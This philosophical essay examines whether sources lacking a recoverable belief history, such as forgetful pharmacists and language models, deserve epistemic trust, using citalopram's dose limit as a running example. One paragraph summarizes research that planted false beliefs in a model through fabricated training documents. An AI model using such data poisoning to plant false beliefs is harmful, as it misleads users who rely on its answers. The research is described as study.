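# Epistemic trust in sources whose beliefs have no retrievable formation history

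## Beliefs whose origin cannot be recovered

Epistemic trust means accepting a claim because a source makes it, without first working out for oneself whether it is true. The source can be a person, a document, an instrument or a computer model. Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or distant places rests on such trust, which philosophers study mainly under the heading of testimony. People usually judge a source partly by its formation history, meaning the evidence, experiences and reasoning that led it to hold the belief. They ask "How do you know?" and weigh the answer. Sometimes this history cannot be recovered. A person may have forgotten where she learned a fact, an old record may carry no name, and a large language model (a program that learns to produce text from a large body of writing) can state a fact with no record of which documents it came from. The problem is to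 explain what would make it reasonable to trust such a source.

### One dose, four sources

A drug's maximum safe daily dose is a useful example because a wrong figure can kill and few patients can check it. The maximum for citalopram, an antidepressant sold as Celexa, is well documented. Its US label used to say that certain patients might need 60 mg a day. The US Food and Drug Administration lowered the maximum to 40 mg in a safety notice, *Abnormal heart rhythms associated with high doses of Celexa* (2011), because the drug lengthens the QT interval (a stretch of the heart's electrical cycle), and a long QT interval can lead to a fatal disturbance of heart rhythm.

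Suppose a patient asks four sources for a drug's dose limit, and all four say 40 mg. The first is a working pharmacist who can cite the trial behind the figure. The second is a retired pharmacist who is sure of the number but no longer remembers whether she got it from a label, a lecture or a colleague. The third is a language model that answers without looking anything up. The fourth is an exact duplicate of the working pharmacist, with all the same apparent memories, who came into existence a moment ago by physical chance.

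The history of the working pharmacist's belief is known. Something also caused the retired pharmacist and the model to give that figure, but neither can now report what it was, so their histories are lost. This loss is a matter of degree and depends on who is looking. The retired pharmacist's old lecture notes may be in a box in the attic. The documents that trained the model may still be on its developer's disks, but having them is a long way from knowing which ones led the model to its figure. *NanoKnow* (2026), a paper on linking what a model knows to its training data, calls finding where a model learned a fact an open research question and studies it on a model whose training text is available.

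The duplicate pharmacist has no history, provided she arises by accident. If a machine had copied her from the original, the copying would causally link the trial to her belief, which would give her an indirect history. Philosophers use closely related cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* describes one from Matthew Frise, in which a demon creates Vic, a perfect mental twin of a man called Ric. Vic has all of Ric's stored beliefs from his first instant. The duplicate pharmacist is an odd source because her citation is good. She will name the trial, and the patient can find it; her only mistake is thinking she read it.

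Bertrand Russell took the idea to its limit in 1921, with the hypothesis that the world began five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. In that world, the trial behind a pharmacist's belief about a drug never took place, and the pharmacist and the printed report of the trial are both five minutes old. Russell did not think the hypothesis worth believing, but he used it to show that everything making up a memory exists now, and that no present or future observation could logically prove that the remembered past happened. A listener therefore could not get proof that a source's history was real, from a pharmacist or anyone else. People take even the histories they ordinarily accept as known partly on trust.

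### Testimony, justification and trust

Testimony, in the broad sense that fits all four sources, is a claim that one party makes and another accepts on the first party's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a stricter definition from C. A. J. Coady, under which a speaker testifies only if her statement is evidence and she offers it as evidence, she has the competence or credentials to speak on the matter, and she addresses people who need evidence on an unresolved question. Elizabeth Fricker drops nearly all such limits on subject and speaker. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes testimony from the speaker's side and testimony from the hearer's side. An act of communication is testimony from the hearer's side if the hearer reasonably takes it to convey the information, whatever the speaker intended.

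A language model seems to fit most easily under the hearer side of Lackey's account, though this is contested. *AI assertion*, a paper on whether such systems can perform speech acts, holds that an entity can assert something only if its outputs have the function of describing and the people it deals with can sanction it. A model that has had only its initial training fails the first condition. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) grants a text-trained model even less, holding that it inherits the artifacts of a practice of testimony but lacks the standing of a participant because it takes no responsibility for its outputs. Both papers address what kind of act the model performs. A patient who reads "40 mg" on a screen still has to decide whether to accept the figure and act on it, and the broad sense of testimony is enough for asking whether doing so is wise.

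Justification is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, whether or not the belief is true, so a lucky guess can be true but unjustified. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified when the process that produced and kept it tends to yield true beliefs. This is one way to explain how a person can forget her evidence and still believe reasonably. The retired pharmacist is not unusual in this respect; George Pappas, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought that people typically lose their original justification. A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. For a patient who believes in the 60 mg limit, the 2011 notice is a defeater. So is the discovery that the pharmacist who told him was drunk, even though it doesn't show that the figure is wrong.

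Trust differs from reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock is disappointed if it fails, but as Annette Baier pointed out, someone who trusted a friend may feel betrayed. Most of the philosophers surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* treat trust as reliance plus some extra factor. They disagree about the factor, proposing the other party's goodwill, her self-interest in keeping up the relationship, or her moral commitments. It is hard to see how a language model or an anonymous ledger could betray anybody. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* (2026) accordingly refers to "warranted reliance" on a model and attributes no intentions to it. Epistemic trust, as defined at the start, covers these cases because it requires only that the listener take the claim on the source's word. Like trust between people, it has a scope. A patient who trusts a pharmacist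 about doses may have no reason to trust her about contract law.

### How a model comes to hold a figure

A language model begins as a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, with arbitrary initial values. Training software feeds it text one piece at a time, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software compares this prediction with the word that actually came next and shifts all the weights slightly to make that word more probable. The aim is to find the weights $\theta$ that maximize $\sum_i \log P(x^{(i)};\theta)$, the total log-probability of a collection of documents $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(m)}$. A model that does well at this will tend to continue "the maximum daily dose of citalopram is" with a plausible number. The formula has no term for where a document came from. If an author's name appears on a page, it is more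 text to predict, and the procedure attaches no label of origin to what the model learns from the page. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) had to insert an identifier into each training document and train the model to cite it before the model could name the source of a fact. According to *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), no single weight encodes a fact such as this dose, and recall arises from patterns of activity spread across the network.

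Parametric knowledge is what a model can state from its weights alone, and models have a great deal of it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia and found that the strongest had encoded over 95% of them, and that their errors came mostly from failing to recall facts they had encoded. So the model in the example is probably not making up the 40 mg figure on the spot, but this leaves open whether it believes the figure.

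A model may have beliefs in a functional sense, meaning stored states that make it assert a claim consistently across different wordings and use it in reasoning. This definition assumes nothing about consciousness. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea. They trained a model on tens of thousands of invented documents that treated a falsehood as true, for instance that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F instead of the usual 350 °F. Then they checked whether the falsehood appeared in tasks that didn't ask about it directly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, and had a second model argue against it over several turns. The planted beliefs often spread into related tasks and survived the argument, though flagrant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held up much less well. This matters for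 anyone judging a source without a history, because a model can hold a claim firmly and reason from it competently even when the claim rests entirely on fabricated documents.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, a model's supposed degree of belief, could predict its answers. They asked each model 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three domains. In one domain, the model had to judge whether a patient should be tested for kidney disease. They inferred the number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order roughly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Predictions for weaker models were much less accurate. The models were judging cases described in the questions, so the results are only indirect evidence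 about stored facts such as a dose.

Others deny that there is any belief to find. In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) describe a language model as making a random walk through likely continuations of text. On their view, true and false sentences come from the same distribution, and the persistence of an answer is a statistical fact that should not be mistaken for conviction. Some behavioral evidence supports them. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, found that models did not always keep to very well-established claims under conversational pressure, although some newer models resisted for longer. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, found that a small model affirmed that platypuses are mammals, that platypuses lay eggs, and that mammals do not. The same paper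 includes a survey of about a hundred researchers on the related question of whether language models *know* things. In 2024, with the models of the time, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% yes, while computer scientists split almost evenly, 31% to 34%.

Much of this disagreement is about what should be called a belief, which the patient doesn't need to settle. He needs to know whether the model would still give 40 mg if he rephrased the question, and whether it would identify a prescription for three 20 mg tablets a day as over the limit. He can test both, and a model that failed these tests would be a poor source whichever theory of mind is correct.

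### What a known history gives a listener

Other ways to assess a source include calibration (whether claims it makes with 80% confidence are true 80% of the time) and verification (checking the claim without relying on the source's word). A known history normally gives the listener five things, and the citalopram figure illustrates each.

Citing the evidence for a belief lets the listener see how strong that evidence is. The FDA reported that it based the 40 mg limit partly on a randomized, double-blind crossover study in which 119 people took 20 mg a day, 60 mg a day and a placebo. The maximum average lengthening of the QT interval was 8.5 milliseconds at the lower dose and 18.5 at the higher. Nobody in the study took 40 mg, so the figure of 12.6 milliseconds for that dose is an estimate based on how the drug's effect varies with its concentration in the blood. The FDA also relied on trials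 that had shown no extra benefit above 40 mg. The limit therefore reflects a judgment that a measurable risk was not worth taking for no gain, rather than a threshold at which hearts stop. A patient who has accidentally taken 50 mg would want to know that, and only the working pharmacist and her duplicate are likely to volunteer it.

A belief's history also shows where its source's competence ends. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a friend warns you that a plant is poison oak, and it matters whether she learned this from a neighbor who knows a bit about plants or from a botanist who studies that species. By March 2012, the FDA's *Revised recommendations for Celexa* (2012) had set a lower maximum of 20 mg for patients who are over 60, have impaired livers, break the drug down slowly, or also take the stomach medicine cimetidine. If a pharmacist says she learned the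 40 mg limit from the 2011 notice, a careful listener knows to ask her about the 2012 revision. A seventy-year-old told only "forty" would not learn that a lower limit applies. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* observes that a source may be reliable on average and still fail to recognize the limits of its reliability in a particular case.

Two sources that agree may not be independent. Suppose the patient thinks 40 mg and 60 mg equally likely to be the limit, and any pharmacist picks the right one nine times in ten. If one pharmacist says 40, the odds in favor of 40 are 9 to 1. If a second worked it out separately and agrees, they rise to 81 to 1, or nearly 99%. But if the second is only repeating what the first told her, the odds stay at 9 to 1, however many colleagues also repeat it. The patient cannot tell which odds apply without knowing where each pharmacist got the figure.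 This problem is especially acute with language models, because two of them may well have learned from many of the same pages.

Someone who knows where a belief came from can withdraw it when its basis proves unsound. Imagine that in 2010 both pharmacists believed in the 60 mg limit, but one remembered that it came from the label and the other remembered only the number. If they hear that the limit is now 40 mg, both can correct their belief. If they hear only that the old label was unsound, the pharmacist who remembers the label can withdraw her belief, but the other will go on saying 60 in good faith. A model's position is similar and possibly worse. Text from before and after August 2011 goes into the same weights, and *Grounding Without Corrective Control* predicts that training preserves the general patterns of a practice more consistently than it preserves the identity of sources or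 the defeaters that should cancel their claims. A model may still end up with the right figure if the correction appeared often enough in its training text.

The least obvious kind of evidence is the effort and hardship a source has gone through. A pharmacist who spent years qualifying, or who once had to telephone a patient about a dangerous prescription, has had reasons to get doses right, and a listener can treat that history as a sign of care. This evidence is weaker than the rest, because people have suffered for false beliefs, and reading a true figure off a poster takes no effort. Still, such a history is hard to fake without some trouble, so people ask about it when they can check little else. The duplicate would know exactly as much pharmacology as the pharmacist, but her account of the same years of study and the same telephone call would be false.

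## What a listener needs from a speaker

Suppose the patient asks the retired pharmacist how she knows that the limit is 40 mg, and she answers that she can't remember. Some philosophers think he may still believe her only if he has reasons of his own to trust her, while others think he may believe her unless he has a reason not to. Philosophers also disagree about what she must contribute, such as knowledge of the fact or a willingness to vouch for it.

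### Believing with and without positive reasons

Reductionists hold that a listener may believe a speaker only if he has positive reasons to think her reliable and no undefeated reason to doubt her. David Hume argued in 1748 that people trust reports only because they have observed that reports usually match the facts. On this view the patient reasons, perhaps without noticing, that people like the pharmacist have usually been right about doses, so she is probably right now. The name "reductionism" comes from the idea that learning from testimony reduces to perception, memory and inference.

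These positive reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony, and C. A. J. Coady objected that hardly anyone could supply them for testimony in general. A person who checks Alice's reports by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, is still relying on testimony. Elizabeth Fricker's version is less demanding. The patient needs reasons to trust only this speaker on this occasion, and he must watch her for signs that she is untrustworthy. Critics described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy think that even this is too strict. A traveler who asks a stranger the way to his hotel seems entitled to believe the answer, though he knows next to nothing about her. Small children learn from their parents long before they can judge anyone's reliability, and Fricker exempts them for that reason. Some psychological research also suggests that people are poor at spotting false testimony, so watching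 the speaker may achieve little.

Reductionism doesn't require the speaker to explain how she knows. Her explanation would give the patient one positive reason to believe her, but he could have others, such as years of good advice from her. However, he can seldom find out for himself whether advice about doses was good. Alvin Goldman studied a related problem, how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. A pharmacist's license is a document and her reputation is what other people say about her, so both are more testimony. So are a model's published test scores and the working pharmacist's account of the trial behind the 40 mg figure. A history helps a strict reductionist only to the extent that he has independent grounds to believe it.

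Non-reductionists reject the demand for positive reasons. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that our trust in others does not come from experience, because it would then grow with experience, whereas it is strongest in childhood and experience reduces it. Coady added that if reports bore no relation to the facts, nobody could work out what the words in them meant. Tyler Burge's 1993 acceptance principle states that a person is entitled to accept a claim that he understands and that a source presents as true, unless he has stronger reasons not to. Burge reasoned that intelligible speech is a sign of a rational source, and a rational source is a sign of truth. The listener has this entitlement even if he has never thought about it.

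By this standard the patient may believe the retired pharmacist. Her forgetting where she learned the limit is not a defeater, since such forgetting is normal, but it would become one if he learned that the limit had changed since she retired.

Burge's principle seems to cover a language model too, since its answer is intelligible and has the form of a statement of fact. But the reasoning behind the principle applies poorly to models. Training makes a model's sentences intelligible whether or not they are true, so their intelligibility is weaker evidence that the source aims at truth. A patient who has heard that models sometimes invent facts also has a reason for doubt, and he can answer it only with a positive reason to think this model is reliable about doses. In practice, the non-reductionist then has to ask roughly the same question as Fricker.

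Jennifer Lackey tested the default with an even stranger source. A man sees aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of their friends. He has no particular reason to doubt it, but he also has no reason to think that the marks really are English or that aliens don't write ironically. Lackey concludes that he shouldn't believe it. Christopher Green replied with a parallel case about eyesight. Someone who suddenly found himself in an unfamiliar place, looking out of what seemed to be a window, would have no evidence that it wasn't a screen, yet we would let him believe his eyes. People's intuitions about these cases differ, and the disagreement is hard to settle. On Lackey's own view, the listener needs enough reason that relying on the speaker isn't irrational, and the speaker must in fact be reliable. This view suits a source with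 no history fairly well, because neither condition refers to the source's history.

### Passing knowledge on or creating it

Many philosophers have thought that testimony can only pass on knowledge the speaker already has. If the pharmacist doesn't know the limit, the patient can't come to know it from her, even if the figure is right. They usually compare testimony to memory, since nobody can know something by remembering it unless he knew it before. Malmgren, in *Is There A Priori Knowledge by Testimony?*, explains that in Burge's version of the comparison both are purely preservative, meaning they keep a claim available without adding justification to it.

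Lackey's best-known counterexample is Stella, a creationist teacher whose faith prevents her from believing that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. She has read the relevant textbooks, though, and in a biology lesson she tells her fourth-grade class that it did. The children believe her, and it seems that they now know it, as they would if any other competent teacher had told them. But Stella doesn't know it, because knowing something requires believing it. So a listener can gain knowledge through a speaker who lacks it.

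A defender of transmission can answer that the knowledge came from the biologists who wrote the textbooks, and that Stella merely carried it. This is a good reply, but it gives up the requirement that the speaker herself must know. Stella's belief is unnecessary, but her history still matters, because if she had taught from a creationist pamphlet, her pupils would have learned something false. The pupils don't need access to this history. They couldn't say which books she read, and she may have forgotten herself. Having a good history is therefore different from being able to report one, and the retired pharmacist lacks only the ability to report it.

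Lackey concludes, more radically, that the reliability of a speaker's statements is what matters. The two readings differ about the accidental duplicate of the working pharmacist. Nobody who knew the limit passed it to her, so a patient can't inherit anyone's knowledge from her. If reliable statements are enough, the patient may still be able to learn from her, provided that her disposition to give correct doses counts as reliable even though it arose by luck.

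Another of Lackey's cases concerns justification. An eye doctor wrongly tells Persia that her drops will make her vision unreliable for three hours. She ignores him, sees a badger in the parking lot, and later mentions it to her friend Fred. Persia had a reason to doubt her eyes and shouldn't have believed them, but Fred doesn't know this and seems entitled to believe her. If so, his justification can't simply be passed on from her.

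An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same problem in another way. One detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone committed a theft, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells you only that there was exactly one thief. You seem justified in believing this, although their combined evidence doesn't support it. I think any listener in that position is reasonable to believe the detectives, but would become less confident as soon as he asked how they knew.

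The listener still has responsibilities. In another of Lackey's examples, Quinn is so infatuated with Kevin that he would believe anything Kevin said. When Kevin truthfully says he is moving to Brooklyn, Quinn believes him, but he would have believed him just as firmly even with strong evidence that Kevin was joking. Lackey denies that Quinn knows Kevin is moving. A patient who accepted every answer from a model regardless of evidence against it would be in the same position, even if the model were excellent.

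### The speaker's word as a reason

Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman think these debates overlook what happens when one person tells another something. On their assurance view, a pharmacist who tells a patient "40 mg" invites him to trust her and takes responsibility for the claim. In telling, as Hinchman defines it, the speaker intends the listener to gain a reason to believe the claim, and to gain it by recognizing that intention. This is supposed to distinguish an assurance, which nobody can give by accident, from evidence such as a fingerprint, which indicates that someone was there whether or not she meant to leave it.

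The view is attractive for sources that can no longer say how they formed their beliefs. The retired pharmacist can't cite the label or lecture she learned from, but she can still say "take my word for it" and accept the blame if she is wrong.

Lackey's objection to the assurance view appeals to eavesdroppers. If a second customer who knows the pharmacist equally well overhears the conversation, she seems to have exactly as good a reason as the patient to believe the figure, though the pharmacist assured her of nothing. A defender could reply that only the patient has a right to complain if the figure is wrong. That seems true, but such a right doesn't make the figure any likelier to be correct, so the view explains what a speaker owes her listener better than it explains why he should believe her. Children are also a difficulty for the view, because they learn from their parents well before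 they can grasp intentions about other people's intentions, which they usually can't do until they are five or six.

### What costs can show

A speaker's commitment can also work as ordinary evidence, if breaking it would cost her something. Suppose a pharmacist gains $g$ from giving a correct answer and loses $L$ if the answer proves wrong. If she thinks she is right with probability $p$, answering is worth her while only when $pg > (1-p)L$, which means

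$$p > \frac{L}{g+L}.$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is nine times the reward for a correct one, a doctor should answer only when she is more than 90% sure. A patient who knows the penalty can therefore infer from her answering that she is confident, even without hearing her evidence. This inference depends on her expecting others to discover her mistakes, and her confidence may still be misplaced.

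Such penalties are common. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and Flenady, 2025) mentions the shame of missing an obvious detail, exclusion from later discussions, and formal punishment for professional malpractice. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes part of human experts' credibility to peer review, rewards for truthfulness, and penalties for intellectual dishonesty.

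Actions can be more convincing than the threat of a penalty. Economists and biologists call an action a costly signal if it is worthwhile for those who have some hidden quality but not for those who would fake it. In 2009, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich applied a similar idea to belief. His "credibility-enhancing displays" are actions that fit what a person says she believes and that she would be unlikely to perform if she believed something else. A forager who says that a mushroom is edible and then eats it gives such a display, because she would expect it to harm her if she thought it was poisonous. Henrich suggested that learners evolved to look for these displays because people can easily say things they don't believe and can gain by misleading others.

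A display shows sincerity, though, and sincere people can be wrong. Suppose a pharmacist recommends a supplement that she sells, and a customer thinks it equally likely that she believes it is safe or that she only wants the sale. If she believes it is safe, there is a 90% chance that it is, and if she doesn't, there is a 50% chance. His confidence that it is safe should then be 70%. He later learns that she takes it every day, which is nine times as likely if she believes it is safe as if she doesn't. He should now be 90% sure that she is sincere and 86% sure that the supplement is safe. No display, however convincing, could raise his confidence in the supplement above 90%, because that is how often she is right when she believes it is safe.

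The effort a speaker puts into finding something out can improve her accuracy as well as prove her sincerity. A pharmacist who telephoned the manufacturer about an odd prescription is more likely to be right than one who guessed. But the effort counts only if it went into a method that works. Ten years of studying astrology can take as much effort as ten years of studying pharmacology without making someone's predictions more accurate, and may leave her less willing to admit that the time was wasted.

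Readers can sometimes infer what the writer of an anonymous record stood to lose by getting it wrong. A merchant who miscounted the stock in his own ledger would have lost money, so even an unsigned ledger deserves some trust for that reason. A language model loses nothing if a patient takes too much citalopram. Its developers can penalize wrong answers during training, though, and this may shape its answers much as the fear of a fine shapes a pharmacist's. Marchal and colleagues describe current models' pursuit of accuracy as largely instrumental, for instance as a way to satisfy a reward signal, but many pharmacists are also careful for instrumental reasons. The important difference is that a patient knows roughly what a pharmacist stands to lose by misinforming him, but usually has no idea whether a model's training penalized mistakes about doses, or how heavily.

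### Informants and sources of information

Edward Craig's distinction between informants and sources of information gives another way to describe what is missing. An informant is a person who tells an inquirer something. A source of information is anything from which an inquirer can work something out, such as a tree whose rings show its age. A visitor who says it is raining is an informant, while one who walks in silently with a dripping umbrella is a source of information. Craig ties the concept of knowledge to informants and holds that someone who lacks the belief in question is at most a potential source of information.

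Stella would then be in the same category as the tree, at least about evolution, but her pupils learn from her differently than a botanist learns from tree rings. The botanist has to do the reasoning herself, using the theory that a tree of this kind adds about one ring a year, while the children just listen. A patient who consults a language model also just listens, and he has no comparable rule for getting from the model's words to the facts.

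Craig also asked how inquirers pick out good informants. They need a property that they can detect and that correlates closely with being right. If villagers want to know whether a tiger is coming, a man at the top of a tree is a good person to ask, and they can see where he is without questioning him. His position shows how he could have come to know, so it is a small piece of formation history. But Craig's requirement allows any detectable property that reliably indicates true answers. *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* applies this requirement to models and concludes that users must be able to inspect and contest the basis of an answer in practice. It warns that citations alone don't achieve this, because users must also be able to tell whether the cited source supports the particular claim.

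### Whether language models testify

Lackey restricts testimony to persons, but her example of the teacher Stella makes the restriction harder to defend. If Stella can testify to something she doesn't believe, a machine's lack of beliefs can't disqualify it. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, report this argument from Billy Wheeler and offer a compromise. They call a machine's output "quasi-testimony" if its makers designed it to seem enough like human testimony to the user, and if it conforms to a norm like the one that would govern a person in the same setting. An automated gate announcement at an airport qualifies. Passengers understand it and rely on it as they would if an employee were speaking.

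Sanford Goldberg's main objection concerns responsibility for particular claims. A thermometer's maker may vouch for its thermometers in general, but nobody at the factory vouches for the reading of 38.2°C that a father gets when he takes his daughter's temperature, whereas a woman who tells him that the clinic is open vouches for that claim. Freiman and Miller reply that human messengers often vouch for no more than the thermometer's maker does. For example, a constable asks after his wife, and his question and her answer, "I'm fine," pass through a neighbor, a woman hanging out laundry and a paperboy. The paperboy takes responsibility only for repeating the message accurately, yet he is surely testifying. This reply works for a message with a known sender, but a model's answer from its weights may have no single original sender.

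Freiman and Miller assumed that machines spoke from scripts in restricted settings, and they said that the notion would need rethinking if this changed. It has changed, and Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, drops that assumption. Standard theories require a testifier to have intentions, to be assessable as a responsible agent, and to be the kind of thing people can trust. He thinks that machines meet none of these conditions and that people learn from them anyway. Intentions aren't always necessary among humans either, since readers learn from Sylvia Plath's posthumously published diaries, though she didn't write them for those readers. He counts an output as "AI-testimony" if it states or implies a claim, an AI generated it without direct human involvement, and the user experiences it much as they would a person's words. Responsibility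 for it falls on the many people and organizations behind the system.

Freiman's account convincingly describes what happens when people consult chatbots, but it is less useful to someone deciding what to believe. Under Freiman's definition, a user gains knowledge if these conditions hold and the claim is true. The definition doesn't require the system to be reliable, so as written it would count a lucky guess as knowledge. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, also defends AI testimony but considers the "quasi" label unnecessary.

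Sparrow and Flenady make the best case for the other side. They follow the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that a speaker who asserts something commits herself to defending it and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, with no thought of leaving, doesn't really mean it. On this account, only someone whom others can hold responsible can assert anything. Machines can't bear responsibility, so they can't testify, and their outputs justify a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for them. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* states the resulting dilemma: either these machines don't speak, or we must broaden our notion of responsibility.

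The argument is strong as an account of assertion, and it explains why a hospital shouldn't accept a chatbot's answer unless someone is answerable for it, but its conclusion about justification goes too far. If a weather station kept sending accurate temperatures after its owners had gone bankrupt, nobody would be answerable for the readings, but they would still be good evidence of the temperature. A model's "40 mg" might likewise be good evidence if there were reason to think its answers about doses were reliable.

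In *On trusting chatbots*, Magnus takes up the difficulty of finding such grounds. He argues that most of the ways people usually judge online claims fail for chatbots. Writing like a physicist is some evidence that a person knows physics, because people generally learn some physics while learning to write that way, but a chatbot can acquire the style without the physics. Testing a source on questions whose answers one already knows works for people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where one's own did. But Magnus found that a chatbot could describe the problem of inductive risk (how the cost of errors should affect scientific judgments) quite well and then get a little-known related thesis badly wrong. When asked about that thesis at the start of a conversation, it had said that it had no information. Asking several chatbots helps little if they share the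 same faults. Implausible answers can still be a warning, as when the chatbot attributed the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis" to James, Popper and Lewis.

These examples come from ChatGPT 3.5 in 2023, and current models are far more accurate and can often look things up. Magnus also claims that a chatbot has no model of anything except discourse, which is stronger than his evidence supports, since he accepts that a similar network trained only on game records formed an internal picture of an Othello board. But his explanation of why the familiar tests work still holds. The tests depend on a rough knowledge of how people come to know things. The retired pharmacist can't recall how she formed one belief, but the patient knows how pharmacists generally form theirs, so he can interpret her fluency and past successes correctly. He has no such background knowledge about a model, so he has to work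 out from scratch how reliable each sign is.

Marchal and colleagues propose to build the missing grounds deliberately. On their functionalist view, a system can produce justified outputs by reliably tracking the truth, whatever its inner states. They want developers to show competence in each domain before wide release, including the ability to tell established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. They also want a system to lay out its evidence, state what would prove it wrong, and be as honest and humble as a good human expert is expected to be. The evidence requirement again depends on formation history, and they acknowledge that a model's stated reasoning is sometimes a plausible story made up after the answer was fixed. The requirement to state what would prove the answer wrong is easier to meet. A model that can't report where it got 40 mg can still tell the patient that a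 current label with a different figure would refute it.

Marsili argues in *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI* that artificial utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees, which would explain why both camps find their own view obvious. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, goes further and doubts that redefining testimony helps anyone decide when to rely on a model. He suggests making that decision by treating models as if they were human testifiers, while keeping track of where the likeness fails. It fails for the patient when he has to judge how much an answer is worth. A pharmacist and a model may give him the same figure, but he can use what he knows about pharmacists to judge her answer, and he needs some other way to judge the model's.

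## Whether a belief's past affects its justification

The retired pharmacist presumably had good grounds for the 40 mg limit when she learned it, and she has since lost them. Philosophers disagree about whether her belief is still justified and, if it is, whether the lost grounds or something she has now justifies it. On a historical theory of justification, a belief's past directly affects whether it is justified. On a time-slice theory, only the believer's present state does, and the past matters only through what it has left behind, such as a memory of the label. If a historical theory is right, the pharmacist's justification may depend on facts that neither she nor the patient can now find out.

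### Reliable processes and a belief's ancestry

The most influential historical theory comes from Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). He observed that wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization produce unjustified beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning produce justified ones. He thought the two groups of processes differ in how often they lead to truth, which is the central idea of reliabilism. Reliability and justification both come in degrees, so someone who had a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpsed it from far away.

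Memory complicates this proposal. If someone puts a falsehood into memory and later gets the same falsehood out, her memory has worked properly. Goldman therefore called a process conditionally reliable if enough of the beliefs that come out of it are true when the beliefs that go in are true. His theory then has two clauses:

- A belief is justified if it results from a reliable process that takes no beliefs as input, such as basic perception.
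- A belief is justified if it results from a conditionally reliable process that takes beliefs as input, such as memory or inference, and the input beliefs are themselves justified.

Nothing else makes a belief justified. The second clause has to mention the inputs because even an excellent memory doesn't correct false beliefs. Suppose a fraction $r$ of the beliefs entering someone's memory are true, and her memory keeps a true belief intact with probability $c$. Then about $rc$ of the beliefs she recalls are true. If her memory is excellent ($c = 0.98$) but her sources are poor ($r = 0.6$), she is right only about 59% of the time.

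The second clause makes the theory historical. The pharmacist's belief today comes from her belief yesterday, and so on back to the day she learned the limit. If every step was sound, she is justified now, even though she can't say why. Goldman gave forgotten evidence as a typical case of a person having a justified belief without knowing that it is justified. He also considered a weaker standard that requires only the last step to be sound. He thought that knowledge requires a sound history all the way back, but he admitted that it is tempting to call a person's conclusion justified when she reasons impeccably from unjustified beliefs, since she has done as well as she could with what she had.

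### The two broccoli believers

In 1999 Goldman described two cases, which Sakuragi (2024) quotes at length in *Successfully remembering a belief and the problem of forgotten evidence*. In the first, Sally read last year in the science section of the *New York Times* that broccoli is good for people's health. She still believes it, but she has forgotten where she read it and has met no other evidence for or against it. Goldman thinks her belief is still justified and that, if it is true, she knows it. In the second case, she read it in the *National Enquirer*, a supermarket tabloid, and everything else is the same, including her general belief that she learned most of what she remembers in a respectable way. Goldman thinks her belief in this case is unjustified, because the tabloid was her only source.

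The *Times* reader has forgotten her evidence, so it is unclear how she can still be justified. The *Enquirer* reader has forgotten that her source was untrustworthy. That fact was a defeater, a reason to doubt her belief, and the question is whether losing it can improve the belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Senor holds that if forgetting good evidence doesn't make a belief worse, forgetting a reason for doubt shouldn't make it better. Jennifer Lackey replies that the two kinds of forgetting can have unequal effects.

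Sakuragi explains why the pair is awkward for time-slice theories. People have forgotten the evidence for much of what they know, so whatever now justifies the *Times* reader's belief must be something common, or most remembered knowledge would be unjustified. The obvious candidate is the feeling of remembering, which the *Enquirer* reader also has.

Goldman's verdict doesn't follow automatically from his theory either. In 1979 he counted only what happens inside the believer's head as part of the process that forms a belief, and both women read an article and believed it. To distinguish the two cases, he needs either a difference in how the women came to trust their newspapers or a narrower description of the process than "believing what one reads." Philosophers still disagree about how narrow such descriptions should be.

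### Justification kept in memory

Many philosophers accept some version of preservationism. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, defines it as the view that a belief that was justified when a person formed it stays justified for as long as she keeps it in memory, unless she acquires a reason against it. Goldman's theory implies this as long as memory is conditionally reliable. Preservationism gives a simple account of the *Times* reader, whose belief is justified because it was justified last year. Strictly, the view covers only beliefs that were justified when formed, but many of its defenders add what Alexander Jackson calls "garbage in, garbage out", the claim that memory also preserves a belief's lack of justification.

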